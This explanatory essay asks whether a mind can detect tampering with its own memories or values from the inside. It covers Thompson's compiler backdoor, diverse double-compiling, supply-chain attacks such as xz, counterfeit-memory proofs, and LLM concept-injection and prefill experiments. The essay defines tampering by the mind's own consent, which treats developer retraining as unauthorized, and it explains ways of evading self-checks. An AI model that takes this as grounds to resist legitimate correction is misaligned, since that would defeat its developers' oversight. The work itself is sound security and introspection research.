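# Whether a Mind Can Detect Tampering with Its Own Memories or Values from the Inside

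## What counts as tampering, and what counts as an inside check

A mind detects tampering from the inside when it works out, using only its own memory and reasoning, that someone else has altered its memories or values. But the intruder may also have altered the memory and reasoning that do the checking, so a check that finds nothing can mean either that nothing was changed or that the check itself was compromised. Philosophers discuss a version of this problem as scepticism about memory, and computer security faces another when malicious software hides from the program looking for it. Researchers now also study the problem experimentally in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by changing a model's internal activity and then asking the model whether it noticed.

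In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring ask whether an idealised agent with unlimited computing power could ever find out if someone erased its true memory and wrote in a plausible past. Intelligence alone does not guarantee that it could, because the agent's memory is part of the world it lives in, and whatever acts on that world can act on the memory.

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as any intentional but unauthorized act that modifies a system, its intended behavior or its data. For a mind, the definition must also specify whose authorization counts. A company that retrains its own software has all the authorization that computer security normally requires, but the software, if it is a mind, may never have agreed. Since the question is what the mind can find out about itself, its own agreement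 is the one that matters. Tampering is therefore a change to a mind's memories, values or checking process that another party makes without the mind's prior authorization. Later approval doesn't count, because an attacker who edits a mind's values can make the mind approve of the edit.

A disk fault or a blow to the head can do the same damage as an attacker. Orseau and Ring distinguish such accidents, like amnesia after a car crash, from adversarial changes, which one agent makes to another's memory for its own purposes. Unlike an accident, an adversary picks the change that the check will miss.

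### Four attackers

A hypothetical digital mind does the accounts of a small charity. It keeps a diary, a file of dated records of what it saw, did and decided. One of its values is that no payment over £1,000 goes out unless two trustees approve it. Every night it runs a checker, a routine that reads the diary and the values and returns "tampered" or "not tampered". The diary, values and checker make up the mind's state, meaning everything stored in it at one moment. Somebody wants the charity to pay a false invoice for £5,000, but only one trustee has approved it.

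An attacker who can write only to the diary might add a record that the second trustee approved the payment by phone on 3 March. The requirement for two approvals is still among the mind's values, and the checker still works as designed, so it can compare the forged record with the rest of the diary. It may find another record showing that the trustee was on a flight that afternoon. But the attacker can change that record too, along with any others that depend on it. Orseau and Ring study roughly this attacker, since the environment in their model can rewrite the agent's memory but not its code.

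An attacker who can edit the mind's values has an easier job, because changing "two trustees" to "one trustee" requires no forged records. The diary still shows that the mind refused forty payments that had only one approval, so the checker can notice that the mind now accepts what it used to refuse. But minds also change their values for good reasons, and under the new rule the old refusals may look like excessive caution that the mind has outgrown. The mismatch is evidence that the values changed, but not of who changed them.

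An attacker who can write to the checker can make the nightly routine skip the payments, or return "not tampered" whatever it reads. The famous case in computing is a compiler that hid its own backdoor. An attacker who can change what the routine consults may not need to touch the routine itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes such an experiment with prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in a language model's own turn, as if the model had written it. The researchers asked a model whether the beginning of its answer was prefill. They left the answer unchanged but overwrote the stored internal trace of what the model had been set to talk about. The model stopped flagging foreign text when the new trace matched it, and flagged its own words as foreign when the new trace clashed with them. So when deciding what an attacker can reach, we have to count everything the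 verdict depends on as part of the checker.

The most powerful attacker can change the mind's whole state and the evidence it receives. This attacker rewrites the diary, the values and the routine, and answers in the second trustee's place when the mind phones to check. There is a formal proof that editing on this scale defeats every inside check.

An attacker's chance of going undetected depends on what they can read and how long they keep access, as well as on what they can write. An attacker who can add records to the diary but cannot read it will eventually contradict something in it. One who can read the checker's code can test forgeries on a private copy until one passes. If the attacker loses access on Tuesday, everything that reaches the mind from Wednesday on is genuine, and some of it may contradict the forged records. An attacker who keeps access can repair each contradiction as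 it appears.

A forged past usually includes forged actions by the mind itself, and a mind that knows its own habits can also ask whether it would have done those things. An attacker would therefore want to predict what the mind would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent is open to endless rewriting if its behavior settles into a predictable pattern, but not if nobody can predict its actions.

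### Inside checks, outside anchors and the trusted part

An inside check, such as the nightly routine, uses only the mind's own state and computation. An outside anchor is a record, key, person or system that the attacker can't reach and that the mind can compare itself with. The second trustee is an outside anchor as long as no one has tampered with the phone line.

Either way, the verdict is reliable only if some part of the arrangement, its trusted part, has not been tampered with. Computer security has a similar concept, the trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. For the nightly routine, the trusted part is the routine and the machinery that runs it. If the mind phones the trustee, the trusted part includes the trustee,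 the line, and whatever in the mind places the call and understands the answer.

A part can be trusted without being trustworthy. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one computer can judge from evidence whether another is in its intended operating state. It distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality that the other system has or lacks. The charity's mind chooses to trust its nightly routine, but running the routine again will not establish that it is trustworthy.

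Orseau and Ring consider an agent with a trustworthy watch, which lets it reject any remembered past that contains more or fewer steps than have actually passed. The watch helps only because the attacker cannot set it, whereas a step counter in the agent's own memory could be forged like any other record there.

If the diary is moved to another machine in another building, it is unclear whether reading it is still an inside check. Clark and Chalmers (1998) raised a similar problem in *The extended mind*, where they asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Gertler retells their example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would simply remember. Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is debatable, but for tampering it is more useful to ask who can write in it.

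Suppose the attacker has broken into the charity's server and nothing else. If the other machine accepts commands only from someone the attacker cannot impersonate, the diary is an outside anchor. But the mind writes in its diary every day, so it probably keeps the password on the server, in which case the attacker has it too and the diary is as exposed as if it had never moved. If the other machine instead accepts new records but lets no one change old ones, only the records from before the break-in are an anchor. The distance between the buildings is the same in all three cases, and only the attacker's access to the diary differs. Even if the diary is intact, the mind still has to read it, so an attacker who controls the checker can make it misread correct records.

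### Detection, identification and resistance

Suppose the diary contains the forged record of 3 March. The mind detects the tampering if it concludes that something has altered its records, and identifies it if it picks out the record of 3 March as the false one. It resists the tampering if it acts as it would have acted without it, whether or not it noticed anything. For example, it might refuse to pay because it always rings the trustee first.

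Experiments on language models show why detecting a change and identifying it should be treated as separate checks. Many of these experiments use concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a known concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) point out that naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the injection, since a model with extra "bread" in its late layers will tend to output "bread" anyway. To report an injection only when there is one, the model must somehow register that its internal state does not fit the context. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming rely on largely distinct mechanisms in different layers.

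Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. When one of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the real concept was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) presents evidence that models have some knowledge of the content. In its tests, a model picked the injected concept from a list of nine, and its picks carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right answer. Perfect knowledge of nine equally likely options would be about 3.2 bits. The paper leaves open whether this knowledge comes from the same mechanism as detection. Whatever the mechanism, studies should report detection and identification scores separately, because a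 mind that detects tampering without identifying it knows that its records are unsound but not which ones to discard.

Detecting tampering is also different from resisting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text written as if a model had said it, on harmless questions of taste such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. They then recorded whether the model flagged the words as foreign and whether it went back to its usual preference. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the two results differed in 32–40% of trials, depending on where the text was inserted. Sometimes the model disowned the words but followed them anyway, and sometimes it accepted them as its own but returned to its usual answer. A test that measures only whether a mind resists tampering will therefore miscount how often it detects tampering, and vice versa.

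### Reading a test result

The detection rate is the share of tampered cases that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of untampered cases that it flags. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether the check can distinguish the two. For example, Macar and colleagues tested a version of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It reported an injection in about 40% of the trials that had one and in 42.3% of the trials that did not.

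What the mind wants to know is something else again, namely how likely tampering is, given the verdict. That depends on a third number, the prior, which is the probability of tampering before the check. Write p for the prior, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(tampered, given "yes") = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

P(tampered, given "no") = p·(1 − d) / [p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]

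Suppose the prior probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000 and the check detects 20% of cases. That detection rate is realistic, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Suppose also, for now, that the check has no false positives. Among 100,000 minds like the charity's, attackers have tampered with 100. The check flags 20 of these and returns a "no" for the other 80, as well as for all 99,900 minds that weren't tampered with. A "no" therefore lowers the probability of tampering from 0.10% to 0.08% (80 in 99,980).

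A "yes" from this check would be conclusive, but only because the false-positive rate is assumed to be zero. If the rate were 1%, the check would also flag 999 untampered minds, and only 20 of the 1,019 minds that got a "yes", about 2%, would have been tampered with. A "yes" would then make tampering about twenty times as likely as before, but it would still probably be false.

Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that figure would fall to 58%, but if it caught them all and raised false alarms on 1 record in 1,000,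 the figure would fall to about 2%. When attacks are rare, the reliability of an alarm therefore depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. A record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless whatever the detection rate, but this tells us little, because 99.998% of records are harmless to begin with.

A mind with a definite reason for suspicion starts with a higher prior. If that prior is 50%, the same check with 1% false positives raises the probability of tampering to about 95% on a "yes" and lowers it to about 45% on a "no". This helps less than it seems to, because the mind gets its prior from its own records. An attacker who deletes the diary's note of last week's break-in also lowers the mind's estimate of how likely tampering is.

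Everything so far treats the false-positive rate as known. In practice, experimenters estimate it from control trials, in which nobody tampers, and they often report zero. Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 control trials on Anthropic's released models. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for estimating how common a complication could be when they have not yet seen one, and the same rule applies here. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate consistent with seeing none, at the usual 95% confidence level. For n above 30, this is close to 3/n. Zero false positives in 100 trials therefore allow a true rate of up to about 3%. Lederman and Mahowald also report zero, from 30 controls on one model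 and 50 on the other, which allows rates of up to about 10% and 6%.

If the false-positive rate is 3%, the charity's mind should take a "yes" to mean a 0.7% chance of tampering, but if the rate is exactly zero, it should take a "yes" as proof. A hundred clean controls are not enough to distinguish these two rates. At this prior and detection rate, a "yes" is more likely right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below 0.02%, and showing that would take about 15,000 clean controls.

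The false-positive rate also depends on the question as much as on the model. Lindsey found no false positives with a prompt that explained concept injection and asked about it directly. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with an injection.

A detection rate is an average over the kinds of tampering an experimenter tried, so it can overstate how often a model would detect tampering by an adversary who chose kinds it usually misses. Macar and colleagues sorted 500 concepts by how often the finished version of Gemma3-27B detected them when they were injected. The model detected 66.1% of injections in the better-detected group and 8.8% in the other. An attacker who had seen those results would use only concepts from the second group, so the relevant detection rate would be 8.8%.

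## The compiler that hid its own backdoor, and similar cases found in use

The best-known example of tampering that survives inspection is a compiler that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s. It gave him a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, although its source code showed no trace of one.

Programmers write source code, which is readable text in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into an executable, a long string of numbers that the computer runs and hardly anyone can read. The compiler is itself a program with source code and an executable, and programmers often write it in the same language that it translates. To make version 8 of a C compiler, for example, they run its source code through the executable of version 7. People who inspect a program's source code therefore rely on the compiler to produce an executable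 that matches it.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, explained the attack in three stages. He began with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. But there is a trick to it, which also works in English:

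Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The program works the same way. It stores most of its own text as data and uses that data twice, once as code and once as a quotation. Thompson pointed out that such a program can contain any amount of extra material and will copy it along with the rest.

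In the second stage, a compiler acquires a rule that then disappears from its source code. C programmers type \n to represent a new line, and the compiler's source code has a rule that is roughly "when you meet \n, output \n". This circular definition works because the existing executable already contains the number that stands for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v for a vertical tab, which has the number 11. The existing executable has no rule for \v and rejects any source code that uses it. So the programmer writes the number 11 into the source code, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with a circular definition like the one for \n. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later version of the compiler contains it, because each version gets it from the one before.

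Thompson's third stage uses both ideas to plant a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that recognized the source code of the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords. When the compiler translated that program, it added an instruction to accept a password Thompson had chosen as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second piece that recognized the compiler's own source code. Whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself, this code inserted both additions into the result, using the self-copying trick from the first stage. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and then deleted both additions from the source code.

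| Source code | Compiler that translates it | Resulting executable |
|---|---|---|
| Clean compiler | Honest | Honest compiler |
| Compiler with both additions | Honest | Bugged compiler |
| Clean compiler | Bugged | Bugged compiler |
| Clean login program | Bugged | Login program with a backdoor |

The attacker needs the altered source code only once. After that, the bugged compiler turns clean compiler source code into another bugged compiler, which does the same to the next version.

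Thompson said he got the idea from an Air Force security review of Multics, an earlier operating system. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, identifies the reviewers as Karger and Schell, who had warned in 1974 that a backdoor in a compiler could survive recompilation.

### Why reading the source code reveals nothing

Reading source code often exposes a backdoor. Around 1994, a developer at Borland added a hidden account with a fixed password to InterBase, a database program. According to Wheeler, versions with the account were on sale for years, but outside programmers found it less than six months after Borland published the source code in 2000. Reading the source code would not expose Thompson's backdoor, because it is present only in the compiled programs the computer runs, and not in the source code of the compiler or the login program.

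Rebuilding every program from the clean source code doesn't help, because the bugged compiler does the rebuilding. A suspicious programmer could read the executable instead, but a compiler is very large, and an attacker can also alter the tools that make an executable readable. Wheeler writes that Thompson's demonstration also altered one such tool, the disassembler, to hide the attack, but the code that Thompson later released targets only the login program and the compiler.

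Compiler writers also have a self-check, the bootstrap test. They compile the compiler's source code with the compiler, compile it again with the result, and check that the two outputs are identical. If they differ, something is wrong. But a backdoor that copies itself faithfully passes the test, because the outputs still match. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, showed this by running Thompson's code, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, on a simulation of 1970s Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918. The backdoored compiler reproduced itself exactly after one extra round of compiling, which removed a difference in a stored file name.

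Anyone with a clean copy of the compiler could have seen that something was wrong by comparing sizes, but someone with only the bugged copy would have no reason to think that 12,918 bytes is too many. Used as a check from the inside, the bootstrap test can find a difference between generations of the compiler but not an addition they all share.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues. He arranged for the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group at Bell Labs to copy the bugged compiler without telling them what was in it. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, because it does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974 and its files carry the date 19 June 1975.

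Several people who had been at Bell Labs discussed the trial in a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Thompson trojan put into practice*. Thompson (2021) wrote that PWB recompiled the compiler and found that it had grown by one byte. It grew by another byte the next time, and PWB experimented with it until the self-copying part broke. He wrote that his own bug had added the extra byte, and that he was not sure PWB ever understood what was happening. At a conference in 2023, he said more definitely that they had broken the backdoor without finding out what it was.

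His colleagues give PWB more credit. McIlroy (2021) wrote that the group found the Trojan horse without looking for it. Linderman (2021) recalled that Larry Wehr, possibly because of the extra byte, listed the named parts of the compiler's executable and found one that was not in the source code. Second-hand accounts conflict. The online notes *Trusting Trust* say that PWB removed the backdoor by accident when it rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a low-level form of the program. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry *"Unix Support Group" event* names a different group as the target, but Cox compared many accounts and concluded that it was PWB.

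The messages are weak evidence about the details, because they date from 46 years after the events and the main witness is the attacker. A copy of the code dated July 1975 did turn up on old tapes that Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, had given to an archivist. But Thompson didn't keep the version with the bug, so nobody can check how the executable grew. Cox points out that it can't have grown by exactly one byte each time, because Unix then rounded executables up to an even number of bytes.

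Most accounts agree that an unintended side effect made PWB suspicious and that the group ended up with a clean compiler. They disagree about whether PWB detected the tampering or only removed it. Linderman recalls that PWB compared the executable with its source code, using a tool that Thompson had not altered. By Thompson's account, PWB got rid of the backdoor without concluding that there was one. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody had detected the attack. He later corrected this on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, where he says that the compiler eventually failed but that he has seen no evidence that anyone recognized an attack. He adds that future attackers may not make the same mistake, which the bootstrap test would have caught.

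Even a correct alarm may not convince the people who see it. McIlroy recalls that when he and Jim Reeds first turned on integrity control in a high-security version of Unix, it reported a violation during startup. They were sure this was a bug in their own system, but the violation was real. Their reaction was reasonable because most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

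Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. Wheeler replies that everybody has to trust other people's work, and that the real problem was the lack of any practical way to verify it independently. His solution, diverse double-compiling, develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998.

Suppose that someone has the executable of a compiler, A, and the source code, s, from which A is supposed to have compiled itself. They also have T, an independent compiler from a different maker. Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from the source code s. The check then has four steps:

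1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, although a bugged compiler can pass this step too.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s with B to get another compiler, C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

B and A will contain different bytes, because T and A translate differently. But if A is honest, the two should behave the same way, because both are translations of s. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2 + 2. Two honest compilers will turn it into different executables that both print 4. When the program is a compiler, its output is another executable. So if A is honest, A and B should produce identical bytes when they compile s, which means that C should be identical to A.

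Now suppose A contains Thompson's backdoor. The backdoor isn't in s, and A had no part in making B, so B doesn't contain it. The C that B produces therefore doesn't contain it either, and doesn't match A. If an older compiler with different source code produced A, the tester compiles the older compiler's source code with T in step 2, then uses the result to compile s.

For this check to work, the tester needs the source code that really went into A, along with every setting that affected the result. The compiler described by that source code must always produce the same bytes from the same input. T must translate s correctly and must not contain the same backdoor. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in it affects this translation. The attacker must also be unable to interfere with the comparison, for example by showing the tester a clean file while the computer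 runs a different one. The tester therefore has to trust T for this translation, as well as the comparison program and the computers that run both.

Wheeler wrote these assumptions in formal logic, used a theorem-proving program to derive three results from them, and had a separate program verify the proofs. The main result is that if C and A are identical, A behaves exactly as s specifies, regardless of how A was made. The second is that C and A will be identical if the source code is the right one, the output is repeatable and A was built the way its makers claim. A mismatch therefore proves that at least one of these assumptions is false, though not which one. The third result shows how to establish one of these assumptions when the tester knows which compiler built A's parent.

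Wheeler then tried the method on four compilers. Two were small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one with a Thompson-style backdoor. Both passed the bootstrap test and correctly compiled a factorial program. Diverse double-compiling produced a match for the clean compiler but not for the backdoored one. When Wheeler looked at the differences, he quickly found code that recognized a login program and changed it.

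The other two compilers failed the test at first, though neither had been tampered with. The small C compiler tcc handled one kind of number conversion wrongly and didn't set the value of two unused bytes, so its output depended on which compiler had built it. It matched after Wheeler fixed both problems. He also tested GCC, a large compiler in wide use, with a compiler from Intel as T. The results didn't match, and the reason took much longer to find. GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, copied one component from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Once Wheeler forced it to recompile everything, the results were identical.

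Two of the three clean compilers initially looked as if someone had tampered with them. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack until someone has traced its cause. Wheeler also tested only one compiler that had been tampered with, so the case for a high detection rate depends on the proof and on how likely its assumptions are to hold.

A match is much stronger evidence. Suppose attackers have bugged 100 of 100,000 compilers, and T happens to contain the same backdoor in 1 of those 100 cases. Suppose also that testers have fixed the ordinary build problems, so every clean compiler matches. Then 1 bugged compiler and 99,900 clean ones pass, and a pass lowers the probability of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Starting from the same 1 in 1,000, a "no" from a check with a 20% detection rate barely lowers the probability. A match is stronger because the attacker would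 also have had to corrupt T, probably without knowing which compiler the tester would choose.

Repeating the check with other compilers makes a pass more convincing, but only if the compilers are independent. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, got identical results on three operating systems with three versions of GCC, and later with tcc. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the systems used for checking had so much in common.

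Passing diverse double-compiling shows that the executable matches its source code, but the source code itself may be malicious. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker puts a Thompson-style backdoor in the source code of version 2 and removes it from the source code of version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the backdoor survives in the executable, and someone who reads only the source code of versions 1 and 3 will see nothing wrong. The safest defence is to repeat the test for every release.

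### Compromised build tools found in use

Attackers have since corrupted the tools that programmers use to build software, usually with simpler methods than Thompson's. The closest to his is the Induc virus, which infected installations of Delphi, a programming system for Windows. Every program that an infected compiler produced carried the virus and could infect the compilers of other Delphi programmers. Antivirus companies identified it in August 2009 by examining finished programs from outside. It is unclear how long it had been spreading, but Sophos, one of those companies, had already received more than 3,000 different infected programs and concluded that the virus had been active for some time.

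In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps. The copy added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps it built, and many of them got into Apple's App Store, including versions of WeChat and Angry Birds 2. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were infected. Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, traced online links to the counterfeit back to March 2015, about six months before its discovery that September. As before, outside security firms found the malicious code in finished apps, and Apple then removed the apps. A developer could have exposed the counterfeit by comparing it with Apple's official copy, without diverse double-compiling.

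The xz backdoor of 2024 was in a widely used data-compression package. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years contributing useful work to the project and had become one of its maintainers. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained hidden code that opened a way into computers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of other software when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the cause and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few that ordinary users relied on.

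Diverse double-compiling would probably have missed the xz backdoor. The attacker had put it in the files that developers download and compile, so any uncompromised compiler would have compiled it into the program. But the backdoor relied partly on a build script that was in the downloadable package and not in the project's public source code repository, and comparing the two would have revealed the difference. A similar comparison stopped an attack on Linux in 2003. According to Wheeler, when someone tried to add a two-line backdoor, the tools that track changes to Linux's source code immediately flagged a discrepancy, and developers soon recognized it as an attack.

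The compromised tool's self-check did not expose the attack in any of these cases. Outside examination exposed Induc and XcodeGhost, while a side effect exposed xz and probably Thompson's compiler. But these are only the attacks that people discovered, so they are little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. A backdoor would not be among them if it caused no delay or change in size and nobody compared the tool with anything else. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the known cases because the number of undiscovered ones is unknown.

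The cases also don't show that attacks as thorough as Thompson's are common. XcodeGhost and the xz backdoor did not reinsert themselves when someone compiled a clean copy of the tool. Wheeler mentions one other compiler that did, but his source is a programmer's story on a question-and-answer website. Known examples may be few because such attacks are rare or because they are hard to find. Cox suggests they might be rare because attackers have far easier options when almost nobody checks whether distributed executables match their source code.

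### Where the comparison with minds holds and where it fails

Much of Thompson's attack carries over to minds. The charity's mind has a file of values that contains "two trustees", and machinery that turns the file into decisions. If an attacker corrupts the machinery and leaves the file alone, the mind can reread its values repeatedly and find nothing wrong. If it distrusts its nightly checker and writes a replacement, it must use abilities that the attacker may also have altered, just as a backdoored compiler compiles its own replacement. Running the checker twice and getting the same answer is no better evidence than passing the bootstrap test.

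Diverse double-compiling is harder to apply to minds because it needs source code that everyone agrees is the right description of the compiler, and no such text exists for a mind. Human beings don't have even a file of values. The charity's mind does, but if the file contains the rule "one trustee", the mind can't tell from the file alone whether the rule is original or an attacker's.

A language model comes closer, since its developers could treat the training data and training program as its source code. They could repeat the training on independent equipment and compare the results, but an exact match would require the same data in the same order, the same random choices, and arithmetic that gives identical results on different machines. Even a match would show only that the model came from that data and program, which an attacker could also have altered.

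Another difference is that a compiler should give the same output for the same source code every time, so a single wrong byte is worth investigating. The charity's mind adds to its diary every day and may learn from what it reads there. Even without tampering, a copy from last month would differ from today's mind in thousands of ways, and the attacker's change might add only one more.

It is also unclear what would serve as the independent compiler. Two honest minds could read the same diary and statement of values and still disagree about an unusual invoice, whereas honest compilers that work very differently can still lead to identical bytes because the source code determines what the result must do. The charity's mind could ask independent judges to assess its decisions, but their disagreement would be much weaker evidence of tampering than a mismatch between executables.

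A mind may be harder to attack than a compiler in one way. Thompson's code searched for specific text in the login program and the compiler. If someone had rewritten the lines that identified the compiler, the bugged version would not have recognized the new source code, and the next compiler would have been clean. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility, and warns that attackers can reduce it by watching for many patterns, so that some still work when others fail. That may be enough for a compiler whose source code changes slowly, but a mind can invent new ways to check itself. To defeat all of them, hidden code would have to recognize checks that nobody has thought of yet, and no program can do this in every case.

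But the attacker may not need to recognize each check. If every check reads the diary through the same routine, the attacker can corrupt that routine and give them all false records. Thompson put his code at a similar point in the compiler, which ran it on each line of source code as it read the line. A new check helps only if it uses something the attacker has not corrupted.

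## Catching a false memory by its inconsistencies: proofs and a worked example

If an attacker has rewritten a mind's memories but not the process that checks them, the mind can search its memories for inconsistencies. Orseau and Ring use the term "counterfeit memory problem" for the question of whether this can work, even for an ideal agent.

Orseau and Ring's agent is based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI has a fixed policy, a rule that determines its next action from everything it remembers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but can't be changed by anything in the game. In Orseau and Ring's version, the environment can't change the agent's policy but can rewrite its memory after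 every action. Two of their other papers, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code.

### True and counterfeit histories

At each step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. Its memory should be a list of these pairs in order. Orseau and Ring call a history true if it meets two conditions throughout:

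1. At the start of step t, the memory contains t − 1 pairs, one for each completed step.
2. Each memory is the beginning of every later one, so the memory grows only when a new pair joins the end.

Any other history is counterfeit, whether an attacker or an accident changed it. The agent can't test these conditions directly, because it has only its present memory and no independent count of the steps. But if its policy is deterministic, the same observations always lead to the same actions, so the agent can work out from the recorded observations what it would have done. By Theorem 1, the history is provably counterfeit if any recorded action differs from the one the policy gives.

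Imagine a much simpler version of the charity's mind, which does one of two things each morning: it rings the second trustee or it waits. Each afternoon, an invoice either arrives or doesn't. The policy is to ring on the morning after an invoice arrives, and otherwise to wait. Here are its real history for three days and three forgeries:

| History | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Result of the check |
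|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Wait, invoice | Ring, none | Wait, none | Passes |
| Monday's invoice deleted | Wait, none | Ring, none | Wait, none | Fails: no reason to ring on Tuesday |
| Monday's invoice and Tuesday's call deleted | Wait, none | Wait, none | Wait, none | Passes |
| Invoice added on Wednesday | Wait, invoice | Ring, none | Wait, invoice | Passes |

If an attacker deletes only the memory of the invoice, the mind still remembers a phone call it would not have made without the invoice. Deleting the memory of the call as well removes the mismatch. Adding a false memory of an invoice on Wednesday requires no second change, because the mind has not yet acted on it. But on Thursday the mind will call the trustee about an invoice that never came.

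Each day has four possible records, so there are 64 possible three-day histories. The policy allows only one sequence of actions for each of the eight sequences of observations, so 8 histories pass and 56 fail. A history forged at random would escape detection one time in eight, or about one time in a billion if it covered thirty days. But an attacker who knows the policy can choose one of the seven false histories that pass.

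As long as the policy is intact, a true history always matches it, so a mismatch proves that something changed the memory. False memories can also match the policy, so passing this check proves very little.

### Cutting the memory short

Since random forgeries of long histories almost always fail, it might seem that nobody could forge the long history of a complex agent. Theorem 2 rules this out. Orseau and Ring prove it by describing an attack:

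1. Let the agent act and observe normally for N steps.
2. Delete the last N/2 steps from its memory, and change the last observation that remains.
3. Start again from the shortened memory.

If N is 10, the agent remembers 50 steps after 100 real ones, and the attacker has altered its memory ten times. The number of alterations grows in proportion to elapsed time, and every resulting history passes the check.

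They pass because the agent chose every action in them. The attacker invents only the last observation, and the agent has not yet responded to it. Its response will follow its policy, so the new record will pass too. The attacker doesn't have to know the policy or predict anything.

The attack also lets someone experiment on the agent. They could show the charity's mind a false invoice, watch it refuse to pay, erase the episode and try again with a different story. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment can learn more from the agent this way than the agent can detect.

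An agent with a trustworthy clock can detect this attack, because the clock shows that 100 steps have passed and the agent remembers only 50. To match the clock, the attacker must replace the missing steps with invented ones, including actions that the agent would have taken, which usually requires predicting the agent's behavior.

### Predictable and unpredictable agents

Orseau and Ring argue that the danger then depends on the agent's goal. They call these results statements rather than theorems because they give arguments without the formalism that full proofs would need.

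The attacker in the model is an ordinary computer program, but the ideal agent does calculations that no program can complete. The attacker therefore can't simulate the agent in general, and can forge the agent's actions only when the agent's behavior becomes simple enough to compute.

This happens to a prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. In one world every observation is 0, and in another every observation is 1. The agent soon learns the pattern in either world, and from then on a program can compute its actions. The attacker's program can store the finitely many earlier actions and compute the rest, so it can produce the exact memory the agent would have at any step if it had always lived in either world.

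By Statement 1, the attacker can alternate between these two memories forever, so that the agent remembers seeing only 0s at one step and only 1s at the next. Both memories have the right length and contain only actions the agent would have taken, so the agent never notices the switch.

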